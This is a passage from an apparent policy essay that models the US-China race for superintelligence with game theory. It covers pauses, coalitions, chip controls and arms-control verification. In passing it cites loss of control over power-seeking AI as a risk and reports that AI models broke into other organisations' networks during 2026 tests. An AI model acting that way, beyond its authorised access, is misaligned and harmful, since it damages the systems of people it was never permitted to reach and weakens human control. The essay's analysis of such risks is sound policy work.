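A now prefers to be careful if B is careful, but still does better to accelerate if B accelerates. Mutual care and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each go after a hare if they doubt the other's patience.

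The change happens when the shared loss exceeds what a country gains by accelerating against a careful rival. Here that gain is 16, because accelerating adds 20 percentage points to the country's chance of coming first, and first place is worth 80 more than second. The further the loss rises above 16, the less trust the countries need. If the loss is 30, A should be careful if it is at least 53 per cent sure that B will be. If the loss is 100, A need only be 16 per cent sure. But some trust is always necessary, because a country whose rival is certain to accelerate suffers the full loss whatever it does.

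Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race tend to assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman reply that, on those same assumptions, a race makes war between great powers and loss of control over AI more likely, and also threatens liberal democracy. However, a decisive advantage also makes losing worse. If coming second meant subjugation, worth −900 instead of 20, the shared cost would have to exceed 200 before mutual care became stable. So their conclusion holds only if leaders think war or uncontrolled AI would be bad enough to outweigh the fear of defeat.

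In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and get smaller returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. In one example, each country stays careful until the other accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. The shared cost is still 10. In a round without AGI, each country gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 4. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 87 to a country and breaking it is worth 71. If the chance is 70 per cent, keeping it is worth 61.3 and breaking it 62.7. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain while AGI still seems some way off, provided that each country can tell when the other accelerates.

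In this version of the model, AGI is equally likely to arrive in any round whether or not the countries accelerate, so the model can show when they would accept precautions but not what they would gain from extra time.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. In its basic game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. The two RAND studies differ on whether repeated interaction helps, but in both a large shared danger can make cooperation worthwhile.

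### Whether governments believe in the danger

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three risks for the United States in an AI race with China: losing the race, going to war, and people losing control of the AI. Fear of losing pushes governments to accelerate, while the other two risks are reasons to hold back.

Many specialists take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 per cent or higher. Politicians are more likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it. Their disbelief makes a preventive war less likely, but it also means the race remains a prisoner's dilemma.

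Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing at all. They do not see the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely to people associated with the United States. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the head of Alibaba has announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, although a company's plans are only weak evidence of what its government intends. If China is still holding back, the United States has more to lose by frightening it into a race, which statements like President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" could do.

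Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States should race first and slow down later, using part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the lead was large enough, and that the American government might not care enough about safety to give up any of its lead. The size of the lead also limits how long a slowdown can last. If the best Chinese models are six months behind, the United States can slow down for at most six months before they catch up.

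### When pausing serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues built a model to test a common criticism of a moratorium on superintelligence, that no state would keep to one because racing is always in its own interest. In the model, two states can either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause to make superintelligence safe, which slows them down. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states. If *C* is 2, a catastrophe is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it.

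For evenly matched states that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to, which is the trust dilemma again.
- If *C* is above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

Pausing alone can make sense here because the state that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first, and would do so safely. Its pause therefore lowers the overall risk from 15 to about 12 per cent.

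A lead makes the stronger state more willing to pause and the weaker one less willing. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. It would then pause whenever its rival did, however small *C* was, but the rival would join only if *C* were above 3.6. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the weaker state tries to overtake it. An agreement between unequal states may therefore have to offer the weaker one something extra. Sharing the benefits would help. If the loser of an even race received 30 per cent of the winner's gains, the states could sustain a mutual pause at any *C* above 0.8.

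These thresholds depend on rough inputs. The 15 per cent risk comes from surveys in which the median estimate for human extinction is often around 5 per cent, but estimates for other disasters are higher. At a 5 per cent risk, the threshold for a mutual pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues also assume that a pause removes this risk completely. If it slowed development as much but removed only two thirds of the 15 per cent risk, the threshold would be about 2.7.

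Anyone who thinks extinction is far worse than defeat will find even these figures low, but some leaders may not hold that view. Taken literally, the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues quote, means that *C* is below zero.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments and the public are raising their estimates of *C*. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe, and in 2023 twenty-eight countries signed a declaration raising concerns about catastrophic AI risks. This is stronger evidence about public opinion than about the views of the few people who would decide whether to pause.

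### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes close to the opposite conclusion, that the size of the possible disaster does not restrain a race at all. The argument starts from a comparison with nuclear weapons. Suppose a first strike costs *I* to carry out, has a chance *s* of disarming the enemy, and brings damage *D* if it fails. If waiting preserves the peace, a state should strike only if the prize is worth more than

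(*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*) / *s*.

In Tan's AI race, *s* is the chance that the new AI is safe. The first state to deploy it wins the prize if it is safe, but if it is not, both states suffer *D*. A state that waits gets nothing if its rival succeeds and suffers *D* if its rival fails. Since the expected damage is the same either way, it cancels out of the comparison, and a state deploys whenever the prize is worth more than *I*/*s*. With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, the thresholds are:

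| Chance of success | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 910 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 1.1 |

If *D* were 1,000, the nuclear threshold at an even chance of success would rise from 102 to 1,002, but the AI threshold would still be 2. Tan calls the range between the two columns the suicide region, where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. For example, if the prize is 50 and the chance of success is even, deploying is worth −26 and letting the rival deploy first is worth −50. Each state therefore tries to be first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. Because a larger *D* widens this region, Tan predicts that a "warning shot", an AI disaster short of a global catastrophe, would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

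All this depends on the assumption that waiting gives no protection. Tan compares deploying with waiting while the rival deploys, which is right only if the rival is sure to go ahead. Suppose instead that the rival will deploy with probability *r*, and that otherwise nobody does and both states get 0. The threshold then becomes

(*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)*D*) / *s*.

With an even chance of success and *D* at 100, the threshold is 2 if the rival is certain to deploy (*r* = 1), 12 if *r* is 0.9, 52 if *r* is 0.5, and 102 if *r* is zero. Tan's AI race and nuclear standoff are thus two ends of one scale, and a nuclear power convinced that its enemy is about to strike is in the same position as Tan's AI developers. The size of the disaster matters if there is even a 10 per cent chance that the rival will hold back, since raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 then raises the threshold from 12 to 102.

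Waiting can also protect a state by leaving more time for safety research. Tan assumes that AI becomes safer with research time, but compares deploying and waiting at the same moment. Suppose the chance of success is 39 per cent after five years of research and 50 per cent after seven, and that the nearest rival is two years behind. If the leader waits, the risk of disaster falls from 61 to 50 per cent even if the rival deploys first. The prize needed to justify deploying immediately rises from less than 3 to about 30.

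Tan's result therefore applies best to the end of a close race, when both sides are ready to deploy and neither expects the other to stop. Tan makes a similar distinction, noting that the RAND model covers the choice countries make before the race begins. This is another reason to reach an agreement early.

Confidence in one's own safety work can make the race worse. If a state thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 49 per cent, then with *D* at 100 it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. According to Tan, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified competing in this way. One remedy is to share safety methods, which would narrow the gap in expected safety. Rendall and colleagues point to a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of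 nuclear weapons.

Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. One of Tan's two proposals for changing the payoffs is to have a developer put up a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed AI without an independent safety certificate. To account for the harm to both sides, the deposit would have to be twice the damage each would suffer, and Tan admits that nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still discourage some reckless deployments.

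The winner could also share the prize. With an even chance of success, *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, the rival's share would have to be about 49.5 per cent to eliminate the suicide region. A 25 per cent share would raise the threshold only from 2 to 4. Modest sharing has a much larger effect in Roussel and colleagues' model, where states already have some reason to fear the race itself. Modest sharing is therefore likely to work best as part of an agreement that also gives each side some confidence in the other's restraint.

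### A norm, a cap and a convention

Lukas Finnveden, writing for Forethought, proposes a norm that nobody should be the first to start an intelligence explosion. This could help in a trust dilemma. In the second payoff table, A would change its choice if the norm raised its confidence in B from 40 to 60 per cent. In the first table, no amount of confidence would be enough, so states would have to back the norm with penalties or threats of sabotage like those in MAIM.

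The norm makes an exception when most other nations approve, so 97 of the other 192 members of the United Nations could approve an American intelligence explosion over the objections of China and Russia. The states most likely to respond with force need real influence over the decision, even if giving each a veto makes approval harder to get. Parties would also have to agree on what counts as starting an intelligence explosion, which is as hard to define here as under MAIM.

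Finnveden also suggests capping the growth of technology and the economy at about five times the 2023 rate. World output grew by roughly 3 per cent that year, so the cap would be about 15 per cent a year, enough to double output every five years. At the cap, a century of technological progress at the 2023 rate would take 20 years, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that much progress in less than ten.

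In the earlier arms-race example, shocks came 15 years apart and hardly overlapped. At 30 times that pace, which Finnveden uses to illustrate explosive growth, new weapons would arrive every six months, and eventually more than nine shocks' worth of extra arms would be left over from earlier shocks each time. Under the cap, new weapons would arrive every three years, and about 1.2 shocks' worth would be left over. If states also learned to adjust twice as fast, this would fall to 0.4. So the cap could prevent most of the build-up, but states would still have to adjust faster than they do now.

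The main weakness of a 15 per cent limit on economic growth is that it limits an average. A country could stay well below it while a secret laboratory made rapid progress on one weapon, and economic statistics would reveal a breach only afterwards. Limits on chips and large training runs, as in MIRI's draft agreement, more directly restrict the AI development that creates the danger.

Other proposals would delay the decision until AI reached an agreed level. *Idea* (MacAskill 2026) proposes that a panel of experts confirm when AI has crossed a defined threshold. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention to decide how to proceed. Finnveden imagines a convention of 1,000 people, drawn from nations in proportion to their populations, whose first round alone would last a year. The leading country might accept a pause as short as a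 month, but negotiators would have to settle most of the terms beforehand. A year would leave time for real bargaining, but a leader only six months ahead would be unlikely to stop that long unless its rivals stopped too.

### What happens when a pause ends

A temporary pause can make the period after it more dangerous. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes the problem of overhang, in which developers stop training larger models but factories keep making chips, so unused computing power accumulates. AI may then improve almost overnight once training resumes. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, developers will have about six times as much after a two-year pause and nearly 16 times after three years. If computing power were all that mattered, AI would soon be as capable as if there had been no pause.

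This could be worse than no pause, because it would combine several small shifts in power into one large one, and large shifts lead to war in Powell's model. Governments that foresaw the jump might also fear ending the pause and so keep extending it, which the essay considers a plausible route to a pause that never ends.

The objection is strongest against a pause that covers only training. The ideal pause in *We're Not Ready* would also stop investment in the hardware most useful for large training runs, though its author is less sure that a partial pause would be good. Governments could also release stored computing power in stages. Neither measure would stop researchers from finding better algorithms, so AI capability might still jump when the pause ended. Even so, the time would not necessarily be wasted, because a jump is less dangerous if states have used the pause to protect their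 weapons and networks.

A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause is useful only if governments use it to set up rules that reduce the risk afterwards. The commenter also warns that a company or country that stops alone gives an advantage to the least responsible developers, and that others have no reason to believe it has stopped without some assurance.

*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* recommends a long slowdown that lasts until superintelligence arrives, so that nobody has to choose the right moment to stop or restart. If growth in computing power fell from 2.5-fold to about 1.6-fold a year, developers would need four years to reach the computing power they would otherwise have in two, but there would be no sudden jump at the end. States would, however, have to enforce the limits for much longer. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually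 to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, so limits on chips would become less effective over time.

A slowdown therefore seems the better default, with short pauses for tasks that states can finish during them. In the earlier cyber example, a two-year pause would leave 25 per cent of the industrial machines exposed, compared with 71 per cent after a six-month head start. Two years would be enough to improve some of the links that carry nuclear launch orders, but not to build a new class of submarine, which takes the United States about 11 years.

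## Building a coalition that holds

Even if the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, a third country could host the training runs they had given up, or sell synthetic DNA to anyone who asked. More members would close such gaps, but each new member can also cheat, hold out for special terms or leave the effort to the rest. Anyone building a coalition therefore has to decide who must be in it, who should join first, what members gain and what outsiders lose.

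### Who has to be in

A coalition's membership should depend on how each threat works. One laboratory that makes mirror bacteria endangers everyone, so a ban has to cover every country that could make them. A single capable country can provide much of the defense against cyberattacks, because a patch for a widely used program protects anyone who installs it. In a race for superintelligence, the few countries near the front matter most, and fifty members without an AI industry would add little.

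The table compares four possible starting points, and its entries are rough judgements. "Middle powers" here means countries such as Brazil, the Netherlands or Singapore, which are unlikely to win an AI race but have technology, money or influence that the leaders need.

| Threat | US-China core | Club of allies | Middle powers | Universal treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of nuclear retaliation | Necessary, but Russia has to join early | Can share protective measures, but cannot limit a rival's forces | Can host talks | Slows the spread of weapons to new states, but does little about existing forces |
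| Engineered diseases | Can set a common standard for DNA screening | Covers many suppliers, but buyers can go elsewhere | Close gaps in screening and detection | The eventual aim, since one careless supplier is enough |
| Mirror bacteria | Best start, together with other scientific powers | Could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent | Can refuse funding and pass national bans | Realistic, because hardly anyone wants the weapon |
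| Cyber weapons | Useful for reporting accidents and for rules on open-weight models | Best start, for sharing patches and early access to models | Gain protection from shared patches | Hard to enforce against secret programmes |
| Autonomous drones | Too narrow without Russia | Can share cheap defences | Can keep pressing for rules | Desirable, but one government can block it |
| Race for superintelligence | Indispensable | Can restrict chip supplies, but may alarm China | Control parts of the chip supply and can mediate | Too slow as a first step |

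No single set of members suits all these threats, so several overlapping agreements would probably work better than one. An agreement among allies is usually the easiest to form. In Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests a multinational AI project without China might still reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed able to restrain the United States. The allies would need a real say over how the project used its AI, and Beijing would have to believe they had it.

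### Why agreements tend to stay small

No world government can force states to keep an agreement, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The economist Scott Barrett analysed such agreements for pollution in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A simplified version of his model shows why self-enforcing agreements often attract few members.

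Suppose that a state gives up 5 by restraining itself, and that its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. A state that acts alone has a net loss of 3, and two states that act together have a net loss of 1 each. Three states that act together receive 6 each and give up 5, so each has a net gain of 1. If one of them left, the other two would lose 1 each by staying, so they would leave too and everyone would end up with 0. All three therefore stay. A fourth state would receive 8 and give up 5 if it joined, for a net gain of 3, but it gets 6 by staying out.

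With ten such states, full cooperation would be worth 150 in total. The three-member agreement is worth only 45, and 42 of that goes to the seven states outside it. Barrett found that self-enforcing agreements attract many members mainly when full cooperation would add little to what states would do anyway.

A penalty on outsiders can change this. A state that joins loses 5 and gains 2 from its own restraint, a net loss of 3 however many others have joined. Any penalty above 3 therefore makes joining worthwhile for every state. But members may not be willing to impose it. If the members together lost 1 for each outsider they penalised, three members facing seven outsiders would each lose about 2.3, more than the 1 they gain from the agreement. Four members facing six outsiders would each lose 1.5, less than the 3 they gain. A coalition may thus need a few founders who join before the penalty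 is credible.

States also differ in size. Suppose that two large states can each provide a benefit of 10 to everyone while losing 15 themselves. If both do so, each gains 5 overall, and if one left, the other would stop too, so the pair is stable without any small states. A small state will still join only if the penalty for staying out is above 3. For a large state that could benefit from the others' restraint without joining, the penalty must be above 5, and large states are also much harder to penalise.

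If only one large state took part, it would need three small partners to come out ahead, with a net gain of 1. The other large state would receive 16 for doing nothing. This would be unfair in a pollution treaty, but in an arms race the outsider also grows stronger than the members, which can wipe out what they gained. American allies therefore cannot make up for China's absence from an agreement to slow the race for superintelligence, however many of them join.

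### Who moves first

The first plan to put nuclear weapons under international control failed partly because of the order of its steps. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, from mining onward. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. No country could veto the punishment of a violator.

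Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. States would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards. He also wanted to keep the veto. At the end of the year the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed because it could not work without Soviet consent.

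The order of steps in each plan put nearly all the early risk on one side. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Gromyko's plan would have taken those bombs away before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

Smaller, alternating steps can reduce this risk. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 30 to a state, but the state loses 60 if it complies in full and its rival then does nothing. It should go first only if it is at least 67 per cent sure the rival will follow. If it can take a tenth of the steps and then wait for the rival to do the same, it risks only 6 and needs to be only 17 per cent sure. This assumes that a rival who takes the first step will also take the rest, and that each side can see what the other has done. Alternating steps work less well if the last step matters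 most, as it might with a state's last few bombs or its last hidden data centre.

Better sequencing might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he might not have given it up on any terms. But the same quarrel over sequencing could easily recur with AI, with the United States demanding inspections before it sells more chips and China demanding the chips first.

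### What members gain and outsiders lose

Exclusion from a valuable trade can serve as Barrett's penalty. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology, including both superpowers, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for sales. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, note that the group began with a commercial motive, to keep competition among nuclear companies fair. If only one exporter insists on safeguards, it may lose sales to the others.

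The group's history also shows how exclusion weakens. India remained outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet in 2008 the suppliers exempted it from their rules after pressure from the United States. Vaynman and Volpe say India had shown that it complied with nonproliferation norms, but the decision was contested. Exclusion is unlikely to last once a powerful member wants the outsider as a customer or an ally. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan got around the rules by selling centrifuge technology through a network of private firms.

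The Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush announced in 2003, requires much less of its members. They promise to use their existing legal powers to help stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials. It has no treaty and no secretariat, which helped it grow from 11 countries to more than 100. However, China has stayed out, and nobody can compel a participant to act.

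Both approaches suit AI chips better than AI models. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and customs officers can seize a shipment of chips but not model weights that someone has already published. A suppliers' group could therefore raise the cost of a large secret project, but it would do little about capabilities that already run on ordinary computers.

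### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would make military uses of AI easier to recognise rather than limit AI itself, because inspectors could hardly check such limits without learning military and commercial secrets.

Rockets offer a precedent for making military AI easy to distinguish from other AI. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while space launchers stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. This made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart, although neither government did it to help arms control. Military AI might similarly carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips or stay on separate networks. Coalition members would share it only with countries that accepted the same standards.

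Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could impose such rules alone, because AI development is widespread and American chip controls did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from building competitive models. They also think an agreement between Washington and Beijing would be too narrow, because other countries and private companies matter too.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. Some buyers pay more for certified goods, as they do for wood with the Forest Stewardship Council's label. Exclusion can also be expensive. The American chemical industry could have lost $600 million a year if it had been left outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments can also provide services that companies cannot, such as the customs checks that support the Kimberley Process against trade in conflict diamonds. Defence ministries are large customers for AI, so a rule that they buy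 only from members would be a strong incentive to join.

The plan's main weakness is that a state could hide military software by leaving the mark off. Inspectors would then need the access the plan tries to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe reply that early commitments make later cheating harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting safeguards. That is a good reason to set standards early, but altered software is much harder to find than nuclear plants.

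The cartel would also have two tiers, with stricter conditions for outsiders. Some countries already object to this kind of arrangement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". It also notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification rules that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic favour. A cartel might therefore do as much to protect its members from competitors as to protect the world from weapons.

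Vaynman and Volpe's conditions for the cartel are that any secret lead is short and brings only a limited advantage, and that being first to AGI does not let a state eliminate its rivals. If those conditions hold, the race for superintelligence is much less dangerous to begin with. The cartel is therefore more promising for drones and other AI-enabled weapons than for that race.

### Giving many states the power to stop a project

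Another proposal, multi-sovereign deterrence, gives more weight to the race. It would turn the threat of sabotage under MAIM into a power that many states share. An international body would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI at a few monitored sites, develop AI there and give members access for approved uses. If a member broke the rules, the body could cut off that member's access to the best models and eventually to computing power.

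Member states would also hold remote off-switches for the chips. Around 30 per cent of members, acting together, could activate them even if the body objected. As a last resort, a single state could attack a site with missiles, as under MAIM.

An example shows the appeal of a low threshold for stopping a project. Suppose there are 20 members who judge independently, and each has a 50 per cent chance of recognising a real danger and voting to stop. The chance that a majority of at least 11 votes to stop is 41 per cent, while the chance that at least six do is 98 per cent. If each member also has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, the chance that six or more do so in the same year is about 0.03 per cent. If any one member could stop the project alone, the chance of a false stop would be 64 per cent a year.

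Real governments do not judge independently. If five members always followed a sixth, that one government could stop everything, and its 5 per cent chance of error would become the whole group's. It could also threaten to use the switch in an unrelated dispute. A remote off-switch would be a target for hackers, particularly if AI had made them much more capable.

Under the proposal, the leading countries would also hand over their greatest advantage before anyone has shown that the new body would be safe. Anyone who captured that body would control most of the world's advanced AI. Shared off-switches and the option of attacking data centres are meant to guard against this, but such an attack could start the war that the arrangement is supposed to prevent.

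Supporters envisage European countries starting a smaller coalition that others could join. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of recent enemies under a common authority. France proposed it in May 1950, and its institutions were working by the summer of 1952. That speed is encouraging, but the members were all on the same side of the Cold War, and none was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage over the others.

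A European coalition could still be useful even if it never grew that far. Its members could pool their influence over the chip supply, bargain for access to safer models and mediate between Washington and Beijing. Under the proposal, they would also warn other states, including the United States, that they might intervene against dangerous projects. This warning could lose them American goodwill long before it gave them any control over American AI.

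### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg, but American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

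After President Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using President Trump's preferred term for AI. The next exchange was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

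The White House set a limit on the US-China superintelligence dialogue from the start. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios insists that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump and Xi again took different positions on AI. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). The main sign of progress on AI was Bessent's account of their understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The two presidents were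 due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Observers disagree about how much common ground there is. After the presidents' Beijing summit in May, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, of the Council on Foreign Relations, found that the two governments meant different things by "stability" in their accounts of the summit.

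These results fit Barrett's model fairly well. A channel for incidents demands little of either side and helps both, so neither has much reason to leave it, but it doesn't restrain them. It could be valuable if an American model accidentally broke into a Chinese network, as models broke into other organisations during tests in 2026. The two sides would need to have agreed beforehand who would call and what they would disclose.

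At the Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a way to go further. Governments would begin with something they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. This order makes sense because the first step doesn't require either leader to give up an advantage.

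China is building its own coalition. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg says it appeals to developing countries by promising to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Two blocs could still adopt the same rules on DNA screening or mirror life, but a supplier that one bloc excluded might find customers in the other.

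### Whether chip controls help

The American chip rule of 19 November took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using chips remotely in other countries, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the fragile improvement in relations.

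Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule that requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H200 chips, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such companies at this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It removes most of a 2025 rule that the government had stopped enforcing, including its controls on model weights.

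Chip controls can help a coalition because, if China cannot catch up quickly, the United States can slow down for safety without losing its lead. The United States could also offer to loosen the controls in exchange for concessions, since Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi's main requests in September.

Controls give a state a reason to join an agreement only if joining lifts them. In the simplified version of Barrett's model, a penalty of 4 on outsiders makes a state join. If the state suffers the same penalty either way, joining still leaves it 3 worse off, so it stays out. American controls currently resemble the second case, because no agreement on AI would lift them. They may even make China less willing to slow down. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a larger lead makes the weaker state more inclined to keep racing.

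The controls may also become less useful in a bargain as China builds its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they may buy under licence, because they were trying to develop alternatives. He thought they were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne. If he is right, the United States still has some time to bargain with the controls. Requiring licences for five more countries could also alienate governments whose support would help a coalition. Brazil, for example, has led efforts to start negotiations on autonomous weapons.

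Remote access to AI chips may be the most useful thing the United States could offer. Washington cannot take back a chip after shipping it to China, but it can require a data centre in a third country to cut off a customer. It could license limited access in return for limits on large training runs, expand that access after each successful inspection, and withdraw it if China broke the agreement. This would also help with the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, because neither side would have to give up everything first. But China would have to depend on computing power that Washington could switch off, and it would probably keep building its own chips as insurance.

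The larger obstacle is that American officials value the controls as a way to keep China behind. Bessent called a continued American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that holds this view will be reluctant to relax the controls even if China accepts limits, and China has little reason to accept limits if it expects the controls to stay. Chip controls are therefore more likely to prevent a coalition with China than to help build one, unless Washington states in advance which licences it would grant in return for which limits.

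## Setting limits that can be checked

If the United States licensed more chips to China in return for limits on training, it would need to know whether China was keeping to those limits. Verification, or checking that others keep an agreement, can rely on satellites and spies, which need nobody's permission, or on inspectors and sensors that the inspected country lets in. Whether a limit can be verified depends partly on how easily a country could hide a violation and what else inspectors would learn while looking for one.

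### What inspectors learn by accident

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though arming is expensive and they should often prefer limits. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the explanation, because a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors who search a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain by attacking.

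Their model shows how much detection a deal requires. In each period, a state that cheats pays a cost *k* and has a chance *λ* of completing the banned weapon. Having the weapon is worth *G* more to the state than being punished. If the attempt fails, the other side detects it with probability *τ*. The deal saves the two sides *S* by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the other side can offer at most this amount as a reward for compliance. Ignoring the discounting of future benefits, the state keeps the deal if

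(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, since the other party withdraws the reward after detecting an attempt or seeing the finished weapon. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

Let *S* be 20, *G* 150 and *k* 1. If a cheat has a 5 per cent chance of completing the weapon in each period, inspections have to detect at least 29 per cent of failed attempts. If AI raises that chance to 10 per cent by speeding up the work, inspections have to detect at least 67 per cent. Suppose that inspections able to detect more than half of failed attempts would expose the inspected side's other forces to attack. A deal is then possible when the chance is 5 per cent but not when it is 10 per cent, although both sides would still be better off with one.

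If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting the weapon was. A method that reveals fewer other secrets can therefore be as valuable as one that detects more cheating. For 13 years, the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles let inspectors at the gates of certain factories weigh or X-ray large vehicles as they left, without entering the factories. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives another example from the same treaty. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from the outside, but only one was banned, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

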